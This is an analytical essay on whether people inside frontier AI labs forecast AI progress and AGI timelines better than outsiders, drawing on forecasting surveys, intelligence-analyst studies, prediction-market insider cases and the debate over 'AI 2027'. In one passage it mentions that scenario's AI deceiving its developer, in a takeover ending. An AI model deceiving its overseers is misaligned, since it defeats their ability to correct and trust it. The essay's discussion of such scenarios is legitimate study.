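### How quickly inside knowledge ages

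An employee who leaves a lab stops receiving new inside information while the public keeps catching up. Buck estimates that after two or three months, on average, what the employee knew on the last day is worth little more than public knowledge. For a secret as well kept as GPT-4, this takes about seven months.

Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" about two months after OpenAI fired him, so he could still have known things the public did not. "AI 2027" came out at least ten months after Kokotajlo left. By then OpenAI had released o1, and any model results he had seen at work were probably public or obsolete. Coxon posted as he resigned, so his information was the most recent, but his thread contained no technical results.

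Kokotajlo's case also shows how old inside knowledge could mislead. In early 2024 he thought a few more orders of magnitude of training on long tasks might be enough for AGI. If OpenAI's staff discovered the limits of that kind of training after he left, his experience there was out of date on a point that mattered to his forecast. Buck doesn't say when they discovered those limits, so this is only a possibility.

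Training methods probably stay secret longer than test results, because a lab can release a model without explaining how it made it. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one lab makes an advance, and then its rivals work out what it did and copy it. Open models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how long this takes. *How far behind are open models* finds them about 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, where developers can't train on the questions. The gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

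These figures may understate how secret methods are. A developer can match some of a closed model's scores by training an open model on its answers, a technique called distillation, without learning how the other lab trained the closed model. The reader who stressed early ideas also believed that labs had kept many trade secrets from the public, even though employees who change labs take a good deal of knowledge with them. That reader could not explain how open models stayed so close to closed ones if this was true, and suggested that the secrets might not matter much.

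Field knowledge lasts longer, because someone who has run large experiments will still know years later what usually goes wrong with them. A former employee's sense of how the company makes decisions may also remain useful until its leaders or finances change. Former employees who stay in touch with old colleagues get newer information too, but Buck also gets it, without needing the job title.

### How far an early look moves a date

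Time horizons make it possible to calculate how much an early look is worth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The horizon must grow by a factor of 167/16, or 10.4, and since 2 to the power of 3.4 is about 10.4, it must double about 3.4 times. If each doubling takes *D* months, the wait is:

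*T* = *D* × log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 × *D*

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. Its 2026 update, which *METR Time Horizons* discusses, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and Anthropic has since given a figure of about four months. The table below shows the wait at each of these rates. It also shows the wait for an insider who has seen a model one doubling ahead of the trend, and the wait for a target of 2,000 hours, about a year of work.

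| Doubling time | 16 to 167 hours | 16 to 167 hours, one doubling ahead | 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 9.5 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 17 months | 49 months |

Seeing an unreleased model does not necessarily change an insider's forecast. If the model does about as well as the public trend predicts for its date, the insider makes the same forecast as everyone else and is a little more confident that the trend is holding. If the model's horizon is twice what the trend predicts, the target date moves earlier by one doubling time, which is three to seven months here.

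The choice of doubling time matters more than the insider's head start. It moves the forecast date for month-long tasks by 14 months and for year-long tasks by more than two years, while the head start is worth three to seven months in both cases. Having seen the next model therefore helps less with more distant forecasts, unless that model also shows how fast progress is going.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so Mythos Preview may already have been well past 16 hours. Employees who run the same tasks on a newer model can't reliably measure above 16 hours either.

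Inside information about the rate of progress would be much more useful than a glimpse of one model, and METR's November report offers some. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor from a four-month doubling time, the 13.5-month wait would fall to about seven months, or five to nine across the interval. This is only an illustration, because points on the index do not convert into hours. METR also warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

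Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, and that the unreleased models rule out this reading. If so, insiders could see a change in the trend that outsiders had reason to doubt. But Anthropic had already published an estimate of the change, 1.7 times, in Haiku 5.5's technical documentation. The newer models raised the estimate to 1.9, which is well within the margin of error, so outsiders who trusted the published figure already knew most of what those models showed.

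### What labs publish about their own research

Anthropic has begun publishing some of what only its staff used to know. On September 17, 2026, it introduced the R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of Anthropic's AI research, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the research and did not reach AL5 on any of it.

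The August figures became public within weeks, and Anthropic says it wants to narrow the gap between what labs and the public know. However, the index measures who does the work, and a lab could hand a quarter of its tasks to Claude without speeding up by a quarter if the remaining tasks held it back. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't inspect. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk.

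OpenAI has published results on research tasks from its own work. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads them as flat. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong and that the field needs better data. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up his view of the data as showing that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process.

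Flat results at OpenAI are compatible with faster progress at Anthropic. The two findings come from different companies, and AI can save researchers a lot of time even if it can't finish a whole task alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting them in this way.

No one has independently checked Anthropic's index or OpenAI's task results. An earlier METR review suggests that such checks are worth making. Published in May, it examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research, and concluded that the company had not adequately supported it. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) notes that Anthropic relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and gave readers only summaries.

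METR examined the speed of research much more closely in its November investigation, but readers faced a similar problem. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from the report of roughly 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

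Readers of the public version therefore have to trust that METR was in a position to know. METR has less at stake than an employee with shares in the company. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also had many kinds of data to compare, which was important because the staff's impressions were so different. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little thought and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's speed. It estimated that the company's work had sped up by a factor of about 2.

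Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own employees. How much the public learns from them will depend on what Anthropic lets them publish.

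## Do people with inside access forecast more accurately?

No published study seems to compare frontier-lab employees' forecasts with outsiders' forecasts on the same questions. The closest evidence is about other groups, such as intelligence analysts with access to classified information and employees who bet on their own companies' plans.

### Forecasts for 2025

From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey asking people to predict how AI would progress during 2025. Every question was optional, and 421 respondents remained after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Dean and Lifland also co-wrote "AI 2027". Epoch AI analysed the results a year later with AI Digest and AI Futures Project.

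Most respondents came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

Epoch AI does not break down the results by employer, so readers can't tell how many respondents worked at a lab or whether they did better than the rest. Ajeya Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford fourteenth, and neither worked at a frontier lab. Their results show that outsiders can finish near the top, but they don't show that insiders would have finished lower. A proper test would compare lab staff with outsiders who had similar experience in AI and forecasting.

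The analysis compares the group's median forecasts with what happened. It also ranks individuals on a leaderboard, with scores from about −6 to 2 (higher is better).

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
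| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The group did well on most of the benchmarks and badly on revenue. Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of these ranges contained the answer for RE-Bench, but only 58% did for revenue.

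Lab employees may know their company's revenue before the public does, but for a forecaster who expected revenue to triple, knowing the current figure would have removed less than a third of the error. The survey's $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by December the companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year. Tripling the older figure gives $14.1 billion and tripling the newer one gives $19.2 billion, but actual revenue reached $30.4 billion. The rest of the error came from the growth rate. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, which nobody could have looked up in advance.

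OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey, which gives a rough idea of how much one piece of inside information could improve forecasts. o3 raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%, and some OpenAI employees must have known this result before the announcement. According to Epoch AI, the median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual outcome, while the median of those made after was about 10% too high. The news therefore made forecasts more accurate, though people slightly overreacted to it. Different people answered before and after, so the comparison is approximate.

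The analysis describes a larger overreaction by its own author, who expected in May 2025 that the FrontierMath score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. The 25% score was OpenAI's own measurement, while the best score Epoch AI found for o3 was about 19%. An employee who relied on the company's number would have started from too high a figure for the test that settled the question.

Other questions depended partly on decisions inside the labs. OpenAI rates the dangers of its models from low to critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. Many respondents expected labs to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests, which contributed to the low forecast for Cybench. Someone who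 knew how a lab handled such results might have avoided that mistake. But respondents could have corrected two other errors without inside knowledge. They failed to extend the existing trend in Cybench scores, and they underestimated how much models could help people with little training to create a biological or chemical threat.

### Industry experts, academics and amateurs

The Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of AI experts in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the experts who work in industry and the computer scientists, economists and policy professionals. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They mostly agreed with the experts, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress.

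These results show what people believe, but it is too early to say which group forecasts better because most of the panel's questions are about future years. People who work in industry also don't necessarily work at frontier labs, so the industry average could hide any difference between lab staff and everyone else.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made an earlier comparison in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), using 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that expert predictions contradicted one another considerably and looked much like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed. Experts and non-experts both most often said that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

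That is a poor record for experts, but it is weak evidence about people with access to a frontier lab. The predictions came from people who had chosen to publish one, and many of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so the comparison couldn't establish who was right. It also predates OpenAI, which was founded in 2015. Unlike Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, the experts had no long record of measured progress in language models to extrapolate from.

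### Analysts with classified information

American intelligence agencies have run the closest thing to a test of whether privileged information improves forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, their research agency, IARPA, paid teams of academics and companies to compete at forecasting world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers without classified access. During the same period, intelligence analysts made forecasts on an internal prediction market, where they traded shares that paid out if an event happened. The price of a share can be read as the probability of the event.

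Seth Goldstein, who managed the programme, and his colleagues compared the two groups on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, report that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.

The comparison used Brier scores, which measure how far probabilities are from outcomes. In the simplest version, a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, and the outcome *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is:

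(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. The project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' market, which scored 0.23. That percentage compares the scores and does not mean the volunteers were right 35% more often.

A simpler claim had already become popular. In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters did about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed by then, and they say they don't know what data Ignatius had seen.

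In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb (2022) call it a common misconception that superforecasters beat the analysts by 30%. They first credited superforecasters with the result themselves, then corrected this after a reader objected. The winning forecasts came from a mixture of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, whom the project chose each year from the top 2% of its participants. There was no superforecaster-only market until the following year, when its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the project's best method. Superforecasters may well have beaten the analysts on their own too, but nobody tested this directly.

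A bigger problem is that the project and the analysts combined their forecasts differently. The project's winning algorithm gave more weight to forecasters with good records, relevant expertise and certain psychological traits, then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The analysts had only a market, and markets work badly with few traders. When the volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

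Goldstein and his colleagues also picked the winning algorithm after seeing how it had performed, which could have made it look more accurate than it was. They replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of its accuracy. According to technicalities and colleagues, the scoring rule also rewarded some volunteers for giving higher probabilities to events that could happen before a deadline, an incentive that traders on the markets didn't have.

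The fairest comparison, between the two markets, shows no clear benefit from classified access. But the markets differed in their participants as well as in the information available to them. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, notes that the participating analysts were self-selected and a small subset of the intelligence community. A reader who replied to technicalities and colleagues added that analysts are specialists, and that the market may have recorded guesses outside their specialties, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble. Classified information might have helped the analysts about as much as a lack of practice or interest hurt them.

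In a smaller study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had five analysts make forecasts before and after reading intelligence reports they had not helped to write. The analysts also estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. On average, reading the reports did not make their forecasts more accurate. When they moved their forecasts in the opposite direction from a report, they tended to be right to do so.

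This design avoids the difference in skill between two groups, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. According to the study, the analysts' market was also more accurate than the reports. Mandel disputes this because the reports often gave no probabilities, so readers had to supply them. The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. Those who were better forecasters themselves also supplied more accurate probabilities for the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two scores, so the study may have measured the readers' skill more than the reports' accuracy.

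People may also overvalue information because it is secret. The same reader who mentioned the rouble cited experiments by Travers and colleagues in which people gave secret information more weight than public information and thought it was of higher quality. An analyst might therefore trust an intercept too much, and a reader could do the same with a former lab employee's hints.

AI research differs from intelligence work, and technicalities and colleagues suspect that expertise could matter more in machine learning, because predicting how models improve with scale requires some understanding of them. They are only 40% confident in this. This expertise is also widely available outside the labs, so even if they are right, that would be more a reason to trust knowledge of the field than access to secrets.

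### Bets on an employer's plans

Inside information seems to have been very useful in some cases on public prediction markets. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with markets such as Polymarket. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the report, OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Outsiders therefore can't tell how successful the trades were.

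The report also identified 77 suspicious positions, many of them about release dates, held by 60 accounts. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires an Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes 13 new accounts that together bet more than $309,000 shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser. These patterns are suggestive, but nobody has publicly shown that OpenAI staff owned the accounts. Large winning bets also attract more suspicion than large losing ones, so such a list is a poor measure of how often insiders are right.

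A criminal case against a Google engineer gives more detail, though it concerns search data, not AI. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Michele Spagnuolo used data from an internal tool to bet on which people Google would announce as the year's top trending searches. He allegedly risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October 15 and December 4, 2025, and made about $1.2 million.

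*FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* (Hively, 2026) reports that the account was right on 22 of 23 predictions. Some may have been easy, because they included bets that particular people would not make the list. A bet on the singer d4vd to come first is more impressive, since Fortune (2026) reports that the bettor placed it even when the market put the probability near zero.

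According to WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, prosecutors say Spagnuolo first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then on d4vd after the internal data changed. If so, his access did not give him the right name at first, but it let him see his mistake before other traders could. No court has established any of this, and Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked for the charges to be dismissed in September.

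Prosecutors have made a similar accusation against an American soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke. The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says* reports that he allegedly made about $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela by the end of January 2026. Van Dyke had helped plan and carry out the raid that removed Maduro. He has pleaded not guilty to fraud.

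These cases look very different from Goldstein's comparison, probably because the insiders' own side controlled the outcome. Intelligence analysts usually have to work out what other governments will do, and even a good intercept may not reveal it. The soldier knew what his own side was planning, and OpenAI employees can know when the company intends to release a browser because OpenAI chooses the date. Plans change and raids fail, but a person who has seen the plan still has a large advantage.

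### From release dates to AGI

To forecast when AGI will arrive, an employee who knows when OpenAI will release its next model must still judge how many more improvements AGI requires and how quickly they will come. By the earlier doubling-time calculation, having seen that model changes the forecast by only a few months.

Brier scores make it possible to compare the value of inside information on the two kinds of question. Suppose the public gives an event probability *q*, and an insider's extra information correctly supports probability *p*. On average, the insider's score will be better by:

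(*p* − *q*)²

If the public gives a product launch a 20% chance of happening this week, and an employee who has seen the schedule correctly gives it 98%, the employee's expected improvement in Brier score is 0.78², or about 0.61. If the public gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, and what the employee has seen justifies 45%, the expected improvement is 0.05², or 0.0025, which is less than a two-hundredth as much. These probabilities are invented, and staff at a lab that had made a decisive breakthrough would have a much larger advantage. But most of what employees see is less conclusive than a launch schedule.

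An advantage that small would also be almost impossible to detect. If AGI arrives by 2030, the employee in this example beats the public by 0.0575. If it doesn't, the employee loses by 0.0425, despite having made the better forecast. The average improvement would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, only after about 1,600 independent questions of this kind. AGI can arrive only once, and forecasts for 2028, 2029 and 2030 are not independent because they depend on many of the same events.

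Forecasters can build a track record on shorter-term questions, but the AI Digest survey suggests that such a record may not show who is right about AGI. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmarks related to AI research, the first group scored −0.014 on average and the second scored 0.059. If the groups were equally accurate, a difference that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

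People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. For example, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away, much later than Lifland expects. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between the two is how far they trust benchmarks as a measure of progress towards AGI. An employee who could see all of next year's benchmark results would still have to judge whether Erdil or Lifland was right.

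Longer-range predictions whose dates have passed are better evidence of forecasting skill. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is one of the few detailed examples, and he wrote it before he joined OpenAI.

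## Does working inside a lab distort a forecaster's judgement?

Employees of a frontier lab learn things that outsiders don't, but they also work among people whose company gains when AI looks powerful and close. SE Gyges, a blogger, argued that this environment shaped "AI 2027", both in a critique called *AGI probably not 2027* and in the online arguments that followed. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called that explanation "completely ridiculous".

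### Gyges and Nanda on "AI 2027"

Gyges accepts that Kokotajlo is sincere and doesn't think OpenAI paid anyone to write the scenario, but worries about what employees hear. A company that raises money on the promise of its technology looks for facts that support the promise, gives time to staff whose projects look promising, and spreads the good news. It has little reason to do the same for bad news. Someone who works there for years may reject most of what the company says about itself and still absorb its assumptions. Gyges doesn't think that leaving in protest undoes this, because such people usually have a quarrel with that particular company and tend to write about it afterwards.

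As evidence, Gyges argues that the forecast's assumptions nearly always match what OpenAI would prefer. Gyges would answer "maybe" when asked whether benchmarks measure ability well, whether their trends will continue, and whether a model that masters them will speed up research a lot, but finds that the team nearly always chose the answer that suits OpenAI. Gyges says most of the shaky assumptions would be worth at least $100 billion to OpenAI if they were true, and doubts that they all favour the company by chance.

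Nanda, who said he hadn't read the whole critique, pointed out that Kokotajlo had expressed broadly similar views, in print and in conversations with him, years before joining OpenAI. He added that most of the main authors had never worked at an AGI lab. Kokotajlo had also been willing to give up millions of dollars of equity to keep his integrity, so Nanda thought it was a stretch to suggest that owning OpenAI stock had warped his beliefs. Nanda also found it arrogant to assume that people disagree because of a hidden bias when they often have reasons.

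Gyges answered that Kokotajlo certainly knew the general idea of self-improving AI before he joined OpenAI in 2022, but that "AI 2027" describes one specific path to it. In that scenario, a company much like OpenAI, with a similar strategy, develops it first. Gyges thinks it unlikely that Kokotajlo held such specific views before he joined.

Kokotajlo's essay "What 2026 looks like", published in 2021, supports Nanda on the general idea and part of the path, since it anticipated reasoning models and AI agents. It stops in 2026, so it doesn't show how he imagined at the time that AI would take over AI research. Nanda's memory of their conversations might fill that gap, but readers can't check it. They could list the specific assumptions in "AI 2027" and mark which ones Kokotajlo had written down before 2022, which neither side did.

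It is also unclear how specific to OpenAI the path is. One reader of *AGI probably not 2027* thought Gyges was wrong to read "OpenBrain" as an alias for OpenAI, though the reader admitted that the scenario invites this. Gyges replied that the company can't be DeepMind, because Google is rich enough not to sell a product it considers dangerous. That is a fair point about Google, but Anthropic also sells its models to pay for research. If Kokotajlo based OpenBrain on OpenAI, he was using the kind of knowledge that readers value in a former employee. That knowledge would distort the forecast only if other labs behave differently in ways that matter to it.

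Nanda's point about the other authors is true, but it is weaker than their number suggests because Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision. The forecasters who wrote the timelines supplement without him gave median dates later than the one in the story. That could mean working at OpenAI had pushed him towards early dates, or that he was already the most bullish of the group before he worked there.

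Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when refusing could have cost him a fortune in equity. This is strong evidence against payment as a motive, and Gyges agrees. Gyges thinks Kokotajlo probably still owns stock or options but calls this "incredibly weak evidence" of bias. However, people can make sacrifices for beliefs they picked up at work, so the refusal doesn't show whether what Kokotajlo heard at OpenAI distorted his judgement.

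The pattern of answers convenient for OpenAI is weaker evidence than Gyges suggests. Suppose the forecast settles ten uncertain questions, each equally likely to go either way. If the questions were independent, the chance that all ten answers would favour OpenAI would be 1 in 1,024. But if all ten answers follow from one belief, that AI progress will stay fast, the chance is 1 in 2. A team whose scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in 2027 has to choose the fast answer to most questions, wherever its members have worked.

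OpenAI would also be unlikely to choose some of the answers. OpenBrain builds an AI that deceives it, and in one ending everyone dies. Another participant in the argument suggested that describing a technology as dangerous always makes it sound valuable too. There is some truth in that, but if praise and warnings both count as advertising, the team could not have written anything that would disprove the accusation.

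Gyges had also misread at least one of the answers. In the scenario, AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, which Gyges took to mean faster than its competitors. A reader pointed out that it meant faster than OpenBrain would progress without the assistants. Gyges admitted the mistake but still didn't believe the number.

Gyges also conceded that the criticism of the text would have been basically the same if Kokotajlo had never worked at OpenAI, and that probably more people outside the company than inside it accept its whole view of AI. If so, Kokotajlo's job isn't needed to explain why he shares that view, which weakens the argument about employment.

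### Four sources of bias

Money, one-sided information, a small circle of friends, and who ends up writing forecasts could each bias what readers hear from former employees, and each would produce different evidence of that bias.

If pay were distorting forecasts, they would change when a person's financial stake changed and the evidence didn't, or people would bet privately against what they said in public. Owning an investment is weak evidence of distortion by itself, because people also invest in what they already believe, as Aschenbrenner, who went on to run an investment fund, may have done. It is also unclear which way equity would bias a former employee. Shares gain value when investors expect powerful AI soon, but they could lose value if warnings about it lead to strict regulation. Gyges adds that a company can pay staff more in stock and less in salary if they believe in its future,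 which gives it a reason to encourage that belief.

To detect one-sided information, researchers would need forecasts from the same people before and after they joined a lab, along with forecasts from similar people who stayed outside. The effect of the job would be:

(joiners' later forecast − joiners' earlier forecast) − (outsiders' later forecast − outsiders' earlier forecast)

Suppose that over two years the median date for AGI moves from 2035 to 2030 among forecasters who joined a lab, and from 2035 to 2032 among those who didn't. The public news that both groups read would account for three years of the five-year shift, and the job would account for the other two. Those two years might reflect the company's hopes or real knowledge that outsiders lacked, and forecasters could learn which only from what happened later.

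The effect of one-sided information should also fade after someone leaves a lab. Only Kokotajlo had worked at one, so comparing him with Lifland is a very small test of this. Their median forecasts for automated coding moved by similar amounts in April 2026, which gives no evidence that OpenAI's influence on Kokotajlo was fading. But they work together, so their forecasts are far from independent. Lab staff also see failures that outsiders don't, which could just as well make them more cautious.

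Shared beliefs can spread without a company filtering anything. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* describes the people who most often predict AGI soon as insular and intolerant of disagreement. The "AI 2027" team's reviewers included Gary Marcus, which counts somewhat against that description. A better test would collect each group member's forecast before they talk to each other, and later check whether their errors all ran in the same direction.

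The circle that shapes a forecaster's judgement may be much larger than OpenAI or San Francisco. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analysis to study how AI research came to concentrate on ever-larger deep learning models. They trace the change to a new idea of scientific progress that took hold in the 1980s, long before OpenAI existed, and give benchmarking a central role. If they are right, Kokotajlo didn't need to work at OpenAI to learn to trust benchmarks, and an academic from the same field isn't an entirely independent check on him.

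Selection in who publishes can mislead readers even if every author is honest and nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 1,000 people have left frontier labs, and 200 of them expect AGI within three years while 800 expect it later. If the first group feels more urgency and 10% of them publish a forecast, compared with 1% of the second, readers will see 20 essays predicting AGI soon and 8 predicting it later. About 71% of the essays will express a view that only 20% of former employees hold. Confidentiality rules and the risk of offending an employer also keep many current staff from publishing. A survey that included people who never write essays would reveal this bias, and asking new employees for a forecast on their first day would show how many already expected AGI soon when they arrived.

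### The case for ending deference

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think readers should give insiders' forecasts less weight. In December 2024, they and Ströbl published *Is AI progress slowing down?* after the industry's predictions changed abruptly. Its leaders had promised for years that bigger models would keep bringing large gains. Then The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models, and within about a month the prevailing view was that test-time compute would drive progress.

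They consider two reasons to trust insiders and find both weak. Labs do have private results, but they put that advantage at a few months at most because so many companies are close to the state of the art, and a few months matters little in a three-year forecast. That fits Buck's later estimate of the internal lead. They also think academia has as much expertise as industry, and that extending a trend line doesn't take much expertise anyway. Business and society also affect how AI develops, and engineers tend to overlook them. Progress on self-driving cars, for example, depended partly on how far people would tolerate experiments on public roads. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a similar constraint in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation. Products that must learn from failures in the real world can improve only as fast as people allow those failures, and a job training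 models gives little special insight into how many they will allow.

Narayanan and colleagues weigh these small advantages against insiders' commercial interests. When Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, he had a reason to talk up scaling because the company needed money. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, which has much less capital than its rivals, and began to say that the age of scaling was over. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that perhaps his new need to impress investors explains the change. A financial incentive could have this effect, but the evidence changed at about the same time, since bigger models were disappointing several labs. The case for commercial bias would be stronger if he had been the only one to change his mind.

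They also think people overestimate what insiders know about safety. Insiders had long hinted that they knew something alarming, but the whistleblowers who came forward were mostly relying on the same speculation as everyone else. In a footnote, they limit this claim to knowledge about the safety of AI systems and acknowledge that whistleblowers revealed new facts about how OpenAI handled safety.

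The best reply is that much of their evidence concerns candour rather than judgement. They accept the reports that labs had trained larger models and held them back. Some people inside those labs must therefore have known about the disappointing results while their leaders were still publicly offering assurances. That is good reason both to distrust what a chief executive tells journalists and to want the honest opinion of an engineer who saw the results. In a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, one participant would give industry leaders' views some weight without deferring to them completely. Another thought that workers speaking off the record would be useful, though still biased.

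Narayanan and Kapoor use "industry leaders" and "insiders" interchangeably, as if both had the same incentives. But Kokotajlo and Coxon had left and were criticising the industry. "AI 2027" did rely on the leaders, though. Its opening, reproduced in *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all predict AGI within five years. The criticism fits that appeal much better than the supplements, where readers can examine the reasoning.

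The track record is also too limited to support the conclusion. Narayanan and colleagues offer self-driving cars as their main example of industry optimism, and say a systematic study of prominent insiders' predictions over the past decade would be interesting. Without one, it is hard to know whether they picked a typical failure. The industry's switch to test-time compute, which they partly explained as a way to save face, also turned out better than that explanation suggests, since reasoning models drove much of the later progress. But the three authors had expected rapid short-term gains from the method, which supports their claim that outsiders can see about as much as insiders.

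In a 2024 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan called Aschenbrenner's case for his timeline "fundamentally an exercise in trendline extrapolation". They also wrote that the AI research community has always been terrible at predicting how far its current methods will go. That applies to academics as much as to lab staff, so it is a reason for all forecasters to be less certain and doesn't favour outsiders. They compared the growth of models to that of processor clock speeds, which stopped rising quickly in the 2000s when manufacturers decided that further increases weren't worth the cost. They argued that whether to keep building bigger models is likewise a business decision and hard to predict. But the people who make that decision can surely predict it more easily, at least for the next year or so.

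Sceptics also have a stake in the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, and it would be awkward for them if the industry's forecasts came true. That is no more reason to dismiss their arguments than Kokotajlo's old job is to dismiss his.

### Are the people closest to the work less sure?

Gyges assumes that people who work close to a technology come to believe in it too much. Some sociologists of science have found the opposite. In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect confidence to grow steadily with closeness to a technology. His example was the accuracy of nuclear missiles, which had become a political question in the United States by 1964, when the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater publicly doubted it.

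The trough is a dip in a graph of how uncertain people are. Uncertainty is high among those who produce the knowledge, because they know how messy the tests were. It falls among people who are committed to the programme and use its results but did not produce them. It rises again among outsiders and supporters of rival programmes. Collins and Pinch similarly claim in *The Golem at Large* that people with more direct experience of a case are often less sure what is right.

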